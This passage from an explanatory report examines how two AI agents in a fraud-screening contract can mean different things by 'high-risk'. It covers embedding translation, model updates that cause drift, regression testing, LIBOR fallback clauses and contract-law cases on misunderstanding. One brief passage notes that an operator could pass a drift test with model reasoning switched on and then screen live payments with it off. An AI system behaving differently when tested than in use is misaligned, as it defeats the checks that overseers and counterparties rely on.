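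A poor fit can also reveal a distinction that one model makes and the other lacks. Suppose A's model separates payments to firms owned by a sanctioned person from otherwise similar payments, while B's model, which has no ownership data, places both kinds together. No rotation can bring A's two groups together, so these payments will show large errors after the fit. Large errors could also have other causes, such as a data-entry mistake. Items that Chen's method leaves unmatched are similarly ambiguous, since the other dataset may simply not contain them.

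### Why average similarity gives no bound on disagreement

If a translator mapped 960 of the 1,000 payments perfectly but produced vectors at right angles to the correct ones for the other 40, its average cosine similarity would be 0.96. That is higher than any average in vec2vec's tables, yet the 40 it got wrong could be exactly the payments that A and B dispute.

The medical records show that this is a practical problem. In translations from GTR to E5, average similarity was almost the same for Wikipedia (0.83) and medical records (0.82), but correct matches fell from 84% to 1%. A simpler method that Jha and colleagues used for comparison had a higher average similarity on the medical records, 0.93, but essentially no correct matches. This can happen when all of a model's embeddings point in roughly the same direction, because a vector near their average is then fairly similar to all of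 them. Dar reports that the average vector accounts for about 30% to 70% of an embedding's length.

The direction of the error matters as well as its size. If a translated vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct one, the part of it perpendicular to the correct one has a length of about 0.39. Spread evenly over 768 dimensions, that error would shift the vector by only about 0.014 in any one dimension, so few verdicts would change. But if the error lay entirely along the direction that separates high-risk payments from routine ones, many verdicts could change, even though the average similarity would be the same.

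Even with a perfect translator, A and B could draw different boundaries, so the companies would still have to compare verdicts on sampled payments.

### Several equally good maps

Suppose payments fall into four equally large clusters at the corners of a square. Without known pairs, a translator can lay one model's square on the other's in eight ways (four rotations and four reflections). All eight fit equally well, but only one matches every cluster correctly. One known pair reduces the eight to two, and a second pair from a neighbouring corner leaves only the correct one.

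Vec2vec's training objectives wouldn't necessarily penalize such an error. A wrong map of this kind preserves distances and produces a realistic set of embeddings. It also satisfies cycle consistency, because if it sends high-risk payments to the routine cluster, the reverse map sends them back to where they started.

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) measured the effect of symmetry in a small network that learned arithmetic in two "languages" with no symbols in common. The arithmetic used 113 numbers that wrapped around like the hours on a clock. With addition alone, the numbers can be relabeled in 12,656 ways that keep every equation true. On a clock with five numbers, for example, doubling everything turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 + 4 = 1, which is also correct.

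Networks trained only on addition got at least 98% of new sums right in both languages, but the two languages' representations of the same number were almost unrelated (an average cosine similarity of 0.015). When the networks also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, only one labelling remained possible and the similarity rose to 0.843. Subtraction fixed only the identity of zero. Each network used both vocabularies, so this is only an analogy for two agents, but it shows that high accuracy in both languages doesn't guarantee that their symbols correspond.

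Payment data are less symmetrical than clock arithmetic. Fraud is rare, amounts have an order and some payments come before others, so a translator is unlikely to swap high-risk payments with routine ones. It could more easily confuse two small groups that look alike, such as new suppliers in two neighbouring countries. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that unpaired alignment works better when a space has less symmetry.

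### Who has to trust the translator

If B supplies the translator, A has to trust B's choice of map and anchors. B could leave small payments to new suppliers out of the pairs, and the fitted map would then be least reliable where the two agents disagree most. Each company should choose some of the pairs and hold back other payments to test the map.

The choice of method also affects how easily an outsider can check the result. Procrustes uses a formula that normally gives the same matrix for the same pairs, so an auditor with both sets of embeddings can recompute it. Adversarial methods such as vec2vec depend on a random starting point, so an auditor who retrained the translator might get a different map or none that worked. The contract should identify the translator and both models by their hashes, because a map fitted to one version of a model may not work for the next.

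Anyone with access to embeddings may be able to recover information about the original text. Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 corporate emails and used an existing method to reconstruct the text. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information, including names and financial details, about 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model. Two companies that exchange embeddings of customers' payments, and any auditor who receives them, should protect the embeddings as carefully as the payment records.

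## When a model update changes what an agreed term covers

Suppose that three months into B's service, the company that hosts B's model replaces it with an update under the same name. The contract's text, both signatures and B's own code stay the same. Someone runs the original 1,000 payments through B again, and B flags 30 of the 80 that A considers high-risk, down from 45.

A would see little of this. B also drops two of its five false alarms, so it flags 33 payments in total, and A would accept 30 of them, or 91%, up from 90%. Raw agreement falls only from 96% to 94.7%. A would receive fewer alerts, of about the same quality, and might conclude that fraud had declined.

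Semantic drift is a change over time in the cases a party applies a term to. A model update is only one of its causes.

| What changes | Example | Does the hash of B's model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | B trains its model on complaints about blocked payments | Yes |
| System prompt | B's operator adds "avoid unnecessary alerts" to the standing instructions | No |
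| Retrieved documents | Someone adds 200 firms to the list of trusted suppliers that B consults | No |
| Accumulated memory | B remembers that A rejected several flags on foreign payments | No |
| The world | Fraudsters switch to small first payments, which B has always let through | No |

A hash of the weights would reveal only the first two changes, and B may not be able to compute one if it rents its model. As the last row shows, the gap between A and B can widen even if B never changes, for example when the retailer's risk officer starts to regard small first payments as high-risk.

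Some evidence supports the less obvious causes. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) exposed models to long series of stories about bullying and betrayal. The models' style and social reasoning changed, though their answers to standard test questions often stayed correct.

### Measured changes in language models

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4 answered 84.0% correctly in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. It also no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

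The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested composite numbers. It found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite", so the behaviour had changed without any clear loss of ability. The study's later version includes composite numbers and still shows a large drop. The two results probably differ because the study drew from all composite numbers, many of which are even or end in 5, while the critique excluded any with a factor below 30.

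The critique also objected to the coding test, which failed even correct programs if the model added any text around them. A format change like this can break B's service, but a schema check would probably catch it the same day. A switch from "prime" to "composite" is harder to notice because every answer still has the right form. That switch would matter to A even if the model's abilities were the same, because A pays for verdicts.

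More recent studies have found that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5's answers to 14 prompts in August and October 2025, in conversations with a simulated user who showed signs of delusional thinking. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, but by October the balance had reversed. The August results came from another project's tests, so differences in procedure may explain part of the reversal.

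*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested how consistently ten models judged moral dilemmas. Between June and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6's tendency to favour an option because of its position on the page roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its tendency to answer differently when asked whether it approved or opposed stayed at −0.273. The first figure is imprecise, but the contrast shows why testing one term provides little evidence about another. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine.

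Drift can depend on whether a model reasons before answering, which an operator may switch off to save money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. B could pass a test with reasoning on and then screen live payments with it off. But Kaplan measured traits such as self-interest and compliance with harmful requests, so this is only indirect evidence about how a model applies a term.

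There is little direct evidence on how fine-tuning changes concepts. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues that found fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses features it already has, rather than creating new ones. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found a comparable pattern across languages. Models ranked moral priorities similarly in all conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88) but gave more lenient verdicts in Chinese.

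If B's update had an effect like that, the repair might be easy. The 15 lost payments would now score just below B's cut-off, and B could lower it. But if their scores were scattered among those of the routine payments, B would have started to use different criteria, and no cut-off would restore the old results without adding many false alarms.

### Pinning a version and testing its successor

The simplest remedy is to pin a version, which means naming an exact release of the model and continuing to use it. But providers eventually retire hosted models. According to the critique of the ChatGPT study, OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months in 2023. Schedules differ between providers and change, so B should check the retirement date of its exact version before it promises A a fixed model. An open model on B's own computers has no retirement date, but its knowledge of fraud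 still becomes outdated.

Other parts of a hosted service can also change while the weights stay pinned. In Huang's example, the model's provider states in its documentation that it may change how it routes requests, filters unsafe content and samples answers. Huang concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", but could not tell which of these, if any, caused the changes in the model's behavior.

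The companies can also version their vocabulary. SNOMED CT keeps withdrawn codes in later releases, marks them inactive and often points to a replacement, so people can still interpret old records. A and B could refer to "high-risk, version 2" in the same way. An auditor could then see which definition applied, but the version number wouldn't have revealed B's update, because the definition itself didn't change.

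A regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that worked before, would have exposed the problem. The companies would keep a list of payments that both considered high-risk and run it through B after every change. A test of ten payments picked at random from the original 45 would miss the problem less than 1% of the time. If the ten were picked from all 1,000 payments, the test would miss it 84% of the time, because only 17 of the 1,000 verdicts changed.

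Some verdicts will change even if the model doesn't. When Huang repeated identical prompts after two to four weeks, Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time. A GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. At those rates, an unchanged Claude agent would alter about one of the 45 verdicts, and an unchanged GPT agent would alter six or seven. Kaplan therefore recommends a null test, which compares two runs of the same model to measure this noise. A loss of 15 verdicts would stand out in either case, but a loss of five might not.

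As with certification and recertification, the companies should hold some cases in reserve and add recent ones so that B's operator can't tune the model to the list.

### Backward-compatible embeddings

B may also store embeddings of past frauds and flag new payments whose embeddings are close to them. A new model usually gives the same payment a different embedding, so B would have to recompute the whole store, which engineers call backfilling. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020), Shen and colleagues avoid this by training the new model to produce embeddings that B could compare directly with the old ones. An extra penalty during training pulls each new embedding towards the centre of its class in the old space.

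*Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) found that models trained with this compatibility penalty were significantly less accurate at matching new embeddings with each other than models trained without it. *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues, 2021) doesn't change how the new model is trained. It stores extra information about each item while the old model is in use, which later helps convert the old embeddings into new ones. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) instead trains each new model alongside a small transformation that converts the new embeddings into the previous version's, so programs built for the old version can keep working.

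These methods require control over training, which B lacks if it rents its model. Even if the embeddings are comparable, the verdicts may still differ, as they can with translated embeddings.

### When the old term has no exact successor

An update could also replace an agent's entire ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

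B could face a milder version of this problem if it switched from scoring single payments to scoring networks of accounts. A network can look suspicious even when none of its individual payments do, so "high-risk payment" would have no exact counterpart in the new model.

De Blanc's solution is to map each state in the new model to states in the old one. If φ(t|s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t, the agent values the new state at

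U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t|s) U_old(t).

A program searches for this map and a second one in the opposite direction. It chooses the maps that make the two models' predictions about the results of actions and the agent's observations match as closely as possible.

In a test, an agent believed that a corridor had four places and wanted to stand at the right end. It then learned that there were five places. The program matched each end in the old model to the same end in the new one with near certainty, so the goal carried over. The new middle place corresponded about equally to the old second and third places. If the goal had been to stand at the old third place, the new fourth place would have received its full value and the new middle place about half.

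An agent can act on half a value, but a contract can't easily use a duty that half applies, so the companies would have to decide such cases themselves. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The program also found different solutions depending on where its search began, so two auditors might get different maps.

### "Comercio" in 1858 and 2009

People have long had to apply old words to new circumstances. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua the San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". By the 1990s, Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists, and Nicaragua had begun charging fees for the passengers. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice decided what the phrase covered.

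The countries first disagreed about "objetos". Nicaragua read the phrase as "with articles of trade", while Costa Rica read it as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court chose Costa Rica's reading, mainly because Nicaragua's made the rest of the sentence, "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", meaningless. It also noted that an unratified treaty of 1857 had used a different phrase for goods, "artículos de comercio". Both countries had translated the disputed phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" in 1887.

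Nicaragua and Costa Rica also disagreed about "comercio". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods and excluded services such as passenger transport. Costa Rica wanted it to include almost any contact between people, including visits by public officials. The Court rejected both readings. It reasoned that parties that used a generic term in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration must have known its meaning was likely to change, so courts should presume, as a general rule, that they intended it to evolve.

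The Court therefore applied the present meaning of "comercio" without deciding whether it differed from the original one. Costa Rican boats could carry paying passengers, including tourists, but the clause didn't cover free transport or government services. In some earlier cases, the Court had kept a term's original meaning, as it did with "dispute" in a treaty of 1836.

"High-risk" is also a generic term, but a one-year monitoring contract gives much less reason to presume that the term's meaning should evolve. More importantly, the Court looked at what "commerce" had come to mean generally, whereas an update to B's model changes only how B uses "high-risk". Even a contract that followed changes in the term's general meaning would therefore not have to adopt B's new usage.

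### The replacement of LIBOR

The financial industry dealt with a disappearing term by writing its replacement into contracts. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars used it to set interest payments. After banks had manipulated the rate and the lending behind it had dwindled, Britain's financial regulator announced in 2017 that it would stop compelling banks to submit estimates after 2021. Most versions of LIBOR ended in December 2021, and the main dollar versions in June 2023.

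Many older contracts provided only for a brief interruption. Some told the parties to ask banks for quotes, while others reused the last published rate, which would have turned a floating-rate loan into a fixed-rate one. In 2020, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) published standard fallback clauses for derivatives, which companies could also add to existing contracts. For dollar contracts, they specified three things:

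- A trigger, such as an official announcement that LIBOR would end.
- A replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which comes from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt.
- An adjustment, equal to the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years.

For three-month dollar LIBOR, the adjustment is about 0.26 percentage points, so if SOFR averages 4% over the period, the borrower pays 4.26%. This fixed adjustment preserves the typical difference between the rates but not changes in it, such as LIBOR's tendency to rise relative to SOFR when lenders worried about banks.

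Some contracts had no workable fallback, and the parties couldn't easily amend them. The US Congress passed a law in 2022 that inserted a SOFR-based rate into many of these contracts. Britain's regulator temporarily kept some versions of LIBOR in publication under a new formula, so contracts that named LIBOR kept working.

A and B could copy the structure of ISDA's clause. The replacement would be a named successor to B's model, and the adjustment would be a new cut-off, chosen so that the successor catches as many of the agreed payments as the old model did. As with LIBOR, the total could stay the same while individual results change, since the successor might catch a different 45 of A's 80 payments.

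The trigger is harder to copy, because LIBOR ended with a public announcement. A notice clause would require B to warn A before changing its model, instructions or data sources, and to give A time to test the new version and renegotiate. But B can report only the changes it knows about, and Huang found no notice from the provider about the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.6. So the contract should also let a test result trigger renegotiation, for example if B flags fewer than 40 of the 45 agreed payments.

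### Meaning at signing or at performance

The companies still have to choose between what "high-risk" meant when they signed and what it means when B screens a payment. Using the meaning at signing gives A the service it agreed to pay for, but someone has to be able to prove what that meaning was. The ICJ could consult documents from the 1850s and 1880s, but once a provider retires a hosted model, nobody can run it on a new payment, and the only evidence left is the verdicts that A and B recorded.

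Reading the term by its meaning when the contract is performed lets the service adapt to new kinds of fraud. But if the term meant whatever B's current model flags, whoever updates that model could change the definition. The contract would therefore need an independent standard, such as the judgement of a named panel of fraud investigators.

Combining the two is probably best for a monitoring contract. The 45 agreed payments, and others like them, would count as high-risk until the contract ends, so B would need A's permission to flag less. Either company could propose adding new kinds of payment, but both would have to approve, and B might reasonably agree only for a higher fee.

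## How contract law treats a term the parties understood differently

If the retailer sued over the 35 payments that B never flagged, a court would have to decide what "high-risk" required of B, even though the two agents meant different things by it. The court could adopt A's meaning, B's meaning or a third, or it could hold that the parties never made a contract. The best-known example of the last outcome is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 case from the English Court of Exchequer.

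### Two ships called Peerless

Raffles agreed to sell 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and the other in December. Raffles offered cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it, saying they had meant the October one. The price of cotton had fallen in the meantime, which gave them a good reason to avoid the contract.

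The seller argued that this was no defence even if it was true, so the court never heard evidence about what anyone had meant. His lawyer said that the ship's name mattered only if the ship sank, which would end the contract. Chief Baron Pollock compared the seller's position to selling goods in warehouse A and delivering similar goods from warehouse B. Baron Martin said it would impose on the buyers a different contract from the one they had made. The buyers' lawyer then argued that there was no "consensus ad idem", or agreement on the same thing. The judges stopped him and gave judgment for the buyers in one sentence, without reasons. The phrase "consensus ad idem", commonly treated as the ground of the decision, therefore comes from the buyers' lawyer rather than the judges.

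Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, rejected that explanation in *Lecture IX* of *The Common Law* (1881). He held that the law has nothing to do with the actual state of the parties' minds and must "go by externals". If there had been only one *Peerless*, buyers who named it while thinking of a ship called *Peri* would have been bound. According to Holmes, the contract failed because the parties said different things. A proper name means one thing, so the seller's "Peerless" and the buyers' "Peerless" were in effect two words with the same spelling.

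Grant Gilmore mocked this reading in *The Death of Contract* (1974), saying that a magician who could make *Raffles* objective could do the same to anything. The criticism has some force, since nothing outside the parties' heads distinguished one "Peerless" from the other. But John Adams replied in a 1975 review of the book that most modern courts would approach the case as Holmes did, and that whether the difference between the ships was important is a separate question. Gilmore doubted that it was, because the buyers never claimed that the time of arrival mattered to them. The historian A. W. B. Simpson argued in *Contracts for Cotton to Arrive* (1989) that it was important, because cotton merchants of the time used such contracts to speculate on prices and could tell from the ship's name roughly when the cotton would arrive.

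Holmes's argument about names doesn't extend easily to "high-risk", because it is a general description. Two parties who apply a description to different cases have still said the same thing, so a court needs another way to choose between their readings.

### Who had reason to know

Courts usually start from the objective theory of contract, which holds people to what their words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe. The leading English case is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a farmer sold oats to a racehorse trainer after giving him a sample. The trainer wanted old oats and refused these when he discovered they were new.

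The court ordered a new trial because the jury might not have distinguished between two mistakes the trainer could have made. If he merely believed the oats were old, he had to pay for them, even if the farmer knew he was mistaken. If he believed the farmer was *promising* old oats, and the farmer knew this, the farmer couldn't hold him to a purchase of new ones. Similarly, B's company may stay silent if it knows A overestimates how much fraud the service will catch. But it can't rely on its own reading of the contract if it knows A takes "high-risk" as a promise to flag small first payments.

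The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American law that courts often follow, deals with misunderstandings in sections 20 and 201. Together, they work roughly like this:

1. If both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning applies, even if outsiders would read the term differently.
2. If their meanings differ and only one party knew what the other meant, the other party's meaning applies.
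3. If neither knew, but only one had reason to know, the meaning of the party without reason to know applies.
4. Otherwise, neither party has to accept the other's meaning. If the difference is material, they have no contract.

A party has reason to know a fact if a person of ordinary intelligence would infer that fact from the information the party has. *Raffles* reaches the fourth step if neither side had reason to know about the other ship.

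In *Oswald v. Allen* (1969), a Swiss collector looked at two of Mrs Allen's coin collections in New York, her "Swiss Coin Collection" and her "Rarity Coin Collection", which also contained some Swiss coins. They agreed on $50,000 for her Swiss coins. He meant all of them, but she meant only those in the Swiss Coin Collection. The appeals court cited *Raffles* and found no contract, because neither had reason to know what the other meant.

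*Frigaliment* (1960) is a better guide to the payment contract because it concerned a general word. A New York company sold frozen "chicken" to a Swiss buyer, who expected young birds for broiling and frying but received older stewing birds. Judge Henry Friendly considered dictionaries, witnesses from the poultry trade and government regulations, which counted stewing birds as chicken. He also considered that the buyer was paying 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, so the seller would have lost money by supplying young birds.

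This evidence didn't fully settle what "chicken" meant. The buyer lost because, as the plaintiff, it had to prove that the word had the narrower meaning. In a later case, Friendly suggested that he might have done better to rely on the parties' lack of agreement, with the buyer still bearing the loss.

In the payment example, A and B attached different meanings to "high-risk", and neither knew it. The result would therefore depend on whether each side had reason to know the other's meaning when they signed.

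| Suppose that before signing | Who probably had reason to know of the other's meaning |
|---|---|
| The retailer sent B a list of past frauds that included many small first payments | B |
| B's brochure said that it flags about 5% of payments | A |
| The retailer accepted a price typical of services that flag 5%, well below the price of those that flag 8% | A |
| B received the list and A received the brochure | Both, so there may be no contract |
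| Neither side received any such information | Neither, so there may be no contract |

A court might well avoid the last two outcomes by deciding the case on the burden of proof, as Friendly did. If A sues for breach and can't prove that "high-risk" includes small first payments, A loses. If B sues for an unpaid fee, B may have to prove that it did what the contract required. The same evidence could then lead to different results depending on who sued first.

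### Why courts rarely find that there was no contract

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) point out in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* that ending the contract always helps the party with the duty and hurts the party with the right. If every dispute about the wording of an insurance policy voided the policy, policyholders would lose their cover just when they needed it. Courts instead tend to read unclear terms against the insurer that wrote them. This rule helps less when two agents negotiated the text together.

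Parties could also escape a bad bargain by claiming to have meant something unusual, so American courts often hold that a term isn't ambiguous merely because the parties disagree about it. And after B has screened payments for three months and received its fee, a court can't easily put both companies back where they started.

The objective theory makes agreements dependable by giving them a binding meaning, but the parties may never have shared that meaning, and neither may have intended it. The treatise chapter *Effect Of Misunderstanding Of Offer And Acceptance Part 3* recognises this possibility, since courts give written words their natural meaning. If a court gave "high-risk" the meaning used in an industry guideline, and that meaning covered 65 of the 1,000 payments, the contract would require neither A's 80 nor B's 50. Like externalist philosophers, the court would look for the meaning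 outside the parties' minds, though for practical reasons.

So a valid contract, or even a final judgment, is no evidence that two agents have shared semantics. If A won its case, B's company would owe damages, but B's software would still flag the same 50 payments the next day. Somebody would have to update the software to use the court's meaning and test whether it applies that meaning correctly.

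### Why people miss these disagreements

People who assume that everyone uses a word as they do rarely ask what the other side means by it. Psychologists call this assumption false consensus bias, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views. Solan and colleagues tested for it with two insurance policy terms that courts had disagreed about. Participants read about workers who became ill after inhaling contaminated sand and had to say whether "pollution" had caused the harm. They also had to say whether "earth movement" had caused the damage when blasting at a ski resort cracked a nearby house.

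The researchers recruited 120 people from a queue in a park and 64 judges at a conference. Each person read one scenario, answered yes, no or "can't decide", and estimated how many of 100 others would give the same answer. The judges made this estimate for both other judges and laypeople. The table shows agreement within each group.

| Group and term | Said yes | Agreement they expected | Said no | Agreement they expected |
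|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, "pollution" | 45% | 61% | 42% | 63% |
| Laypeople, "earth movement" | 40% | 67% | 40% | 63% |
| Judges, "pollution" | 12% | 70% | 61% | 69% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | 23% | 71% | 71% | 73% |

Laypeople on both sides thought they were in a clear majority, but neither side was. The bias appeared whether a "yes" meant the insurer had to pay or didn't have to, so it doesn't seem to come from sympathy with one party.

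Judges agreed with each other more than laypeople did, but the few judges who said yes were as confident that others shared their view as those who said no. Judges also overestimated how many laypeople would agree with them, by an average of 17 percentage points for "pollution" and 22 for "earth movement". This matters because a judge who thinks a term has only one reasonable meaning may refuse to hear evidence of what the parties intended. The court might then never see the evidence most likely to reveal a misunderstanding, such as A's list of past frauds.

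Evidence from two terms and 184 people is limited, but a larger study found the same bias. For *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,380 people online and used 138 insurance scenarios. In one, a policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and a strong wind drove waves from a lake into a house. In the 46 scenarios designed to be controversial, participants overestimated agreement with their own answer by an average of 15 points. The researchers also misjudged some cases. They expected most people to deny coverage in another 46 scenarios, but only 72% of the answers were "no".

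The variation extends beyond legal terms. In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. They asked each question twice, and participants repeated their answer 86% of the time. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. From the earlier similarity judgements, the researchers estimated that two random people have the same concept of an animal 14% to 70% of the time, depending on the animal, and of a politician 13% to 33% of the time.

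People had some awareness of these differences, since their estimates of agreement rose somewhat where actual agreement was higher (a rank correlation of 0.45). The insurance studies are more relevant to contracts because they asked whether a term covers a particular event. Even though the tasks were so different, participants in each expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them.

### Surveys and language models as guides to ordinary meaning

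*Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes that courts settle disputed terms with large representative surveys and adopt the majority's meaning. This would correct for false consensus in a judge's own reading, but a majority may not exist. In Solan's "pollution" scenario, 45% of laypeople said yes, 42% said no and the rest couldn't decide. For "high-risk payment", a court would also have to choose whom to survey, since most people have no view on how to classify payments to new suppliers.

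Some judges and scholars have suggested asking a language model instead, which is faster and cheaper. In 2024, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, where a contractor wanted his insurer to cover a claim about an in-ground trampoline. He later did the same with "physically restrained" in *United States v. Deleon*, where the parties disputed whether the phrase covers threatening someone with a gun. Newsom argued that the models can predict how people use words because they learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing. In *Deleon*, he described them more modestly as an aid alongside dictionaries and other tools.

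In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the 138 insurance scenarios, for which they already had people's answers. They put each scenario to 14 open models and GPT-4 in nine wordings. One asked whether the claim was covered, "yes or no", another reversed the order to "no or yes", and a third asked whether it was *not* covered. Small changes like these could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's.

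The legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who support using language models to interpret contracts, argue that the method needn't be perfect as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. But a party could try dozens of wordings and show the court only the one it liked. When Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of Hoffman and Arbel's five test questions, the models' answers varied considerably with the wording. Courts could reduce this risk by requiring parties to submit the full distribution of answers to many wordings fixed in advance.

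*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that three models contradicted themselves on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of 500 legal questions when asked again in the same words. This instability would give a judge only weak evidence that a contract term is ambiguous, because just 24 questions were unstable for all three models, so most of the instability came from the particular model rather than the question.

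Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but consistent answers could still differ from what people mean. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that a model asked about meaning draws mostly on what people have written *about* words, such as dictionary entries, and less on how people use them. Different models also often make the same mistakes, so the court's model might misread a term the same way one of the agents did.

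### Contracts made by programs

The law is fairly well settled that programs can form contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, allows this even if no person reviewed what the programs did. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may choose to enact and which takes a similar position. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out.

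Under the Model Law, the other party also can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. This rule might protect A's company if its agent offered 100 times the usual fee. It would help less with the term "high-risk", because both companies expected their agents to accept that wording.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade. B2C2 used automated software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's price data, and B2C2's program sold the cryptocurrency ether to other customers for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were mistaken.

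Four of the five judges rejected this defence. B2C2's program was deterministic, doing only what its instructions required, so they considered what its programmer knew. They asked whether he had written it knowing that only a mistaken party would accept such prices, and whether he meant to take advantage. He had set extreme prices as a precaution in case market data ran out, and the court found that he had no such knowledge. The majority also held that the mistake was about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the trades. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

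The majority's approach works tolerably well for a program whose author chose its prices, but badly for a language-model agent, because the model's developers probably never thought about small payments to new suppliers. If only the developers' knowledge counted, neither side would know or have reason to know what the other side's agent meant, and many misunderstandings would reach the fourth step of the *Restatement* procedure.

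Law reformers have mostly expected existing law to adapt. In 2021, the Law Commission of England and Wales concluded that current law could accommodate smart legal contracts, binding agreements that a program performs at least partly by itself. It suggested reading terms written in code as a "reasonable coder" would understand them. Under that test, the code's meaning could differ from what a faulty program does. A and B wrote their contract in English, so the usual test of a reasonable reader would apply instead.

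In 2025, the European Law Institute, a network of legal scholars and practitioners, published model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The rules cover matters such as when an assistant's actions bind the consumer and what control the consumer must keep. The Law Commission's discussion paper on AI and the law, published the same year, pointed out that tests based on a person's knowledge or intention become hard to apply when an autonomous system acts. Attribution rules bind the two companies to what A and B signed, but they don't determine which payments the signed words cover.

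### What an agent has reason to know

"Reason to know" may be easier to apply to AI agents than knowledge, because it depends on the information a party had, not on its mental state. A court could look at what B had received before signing. If B's log contains the retailer's list of past frauds, B's company shouldn't be able to dismiss the list because no employee read it. The law already attributes much of what human agents know to the people they act for, and a company that profits from replacing human agents with software has a weak claim to better treatment.

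The court would then have to decide what an agent should have inferred from that information. According to a comment in the *Restatement*, a person of superior intelligence has reason to know whatever someone of that intelligence would infer. If courts applied this to software, a more capable agent could have to notice more. An agent that can read 10,000 old messages in a minute might have reason to know of a hint in one of them that a busy manager would miss.

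The "reason to know" standard should require that B had information suggesting A used a particular reading, not just that B could have thought of it. If asked, most language models could list several readings of "high-risk", including A's. If that ability were enough, every agent would have reason to know every plausible meaning, and the test would no longer distinguish between the parties.

One way to apply the standard is to give the same version of B's model the same messages and see whether it detects the difference. The result would depend heavily on the question. "Does A use 'high-risk' differently from you?" hints at the answer, and nothing in the original negotiation did. If the model is still available, a fairer test would be to replay the negotiation many times without that question and count how often the model asks for clarification.

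How hard it is to check should matter too, and agents can easily compare their verdicts on sample payments. Once such tests are common, a company that skips one may have trouble arguing that it had no reason to suspect a difference.

But that reasoning applies equally to both sides. If A and B could each have run the test, each arguably had reason to know the other's meaning, and the *Restatement* then gives neither meaning priority. A wider duty to check could therefore cause more contracts to fail. The parties can avoid this with a clause stating who must run the test and whose reading applies if nobody does. Without one, it would make sense to place the duty on the side that drafted the term or sells the expertise, which here is probably B's company. The duty would make less sense if both companies had left "high-risk" vague on purpose.

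## Agreements that are left ambiguous on purpose

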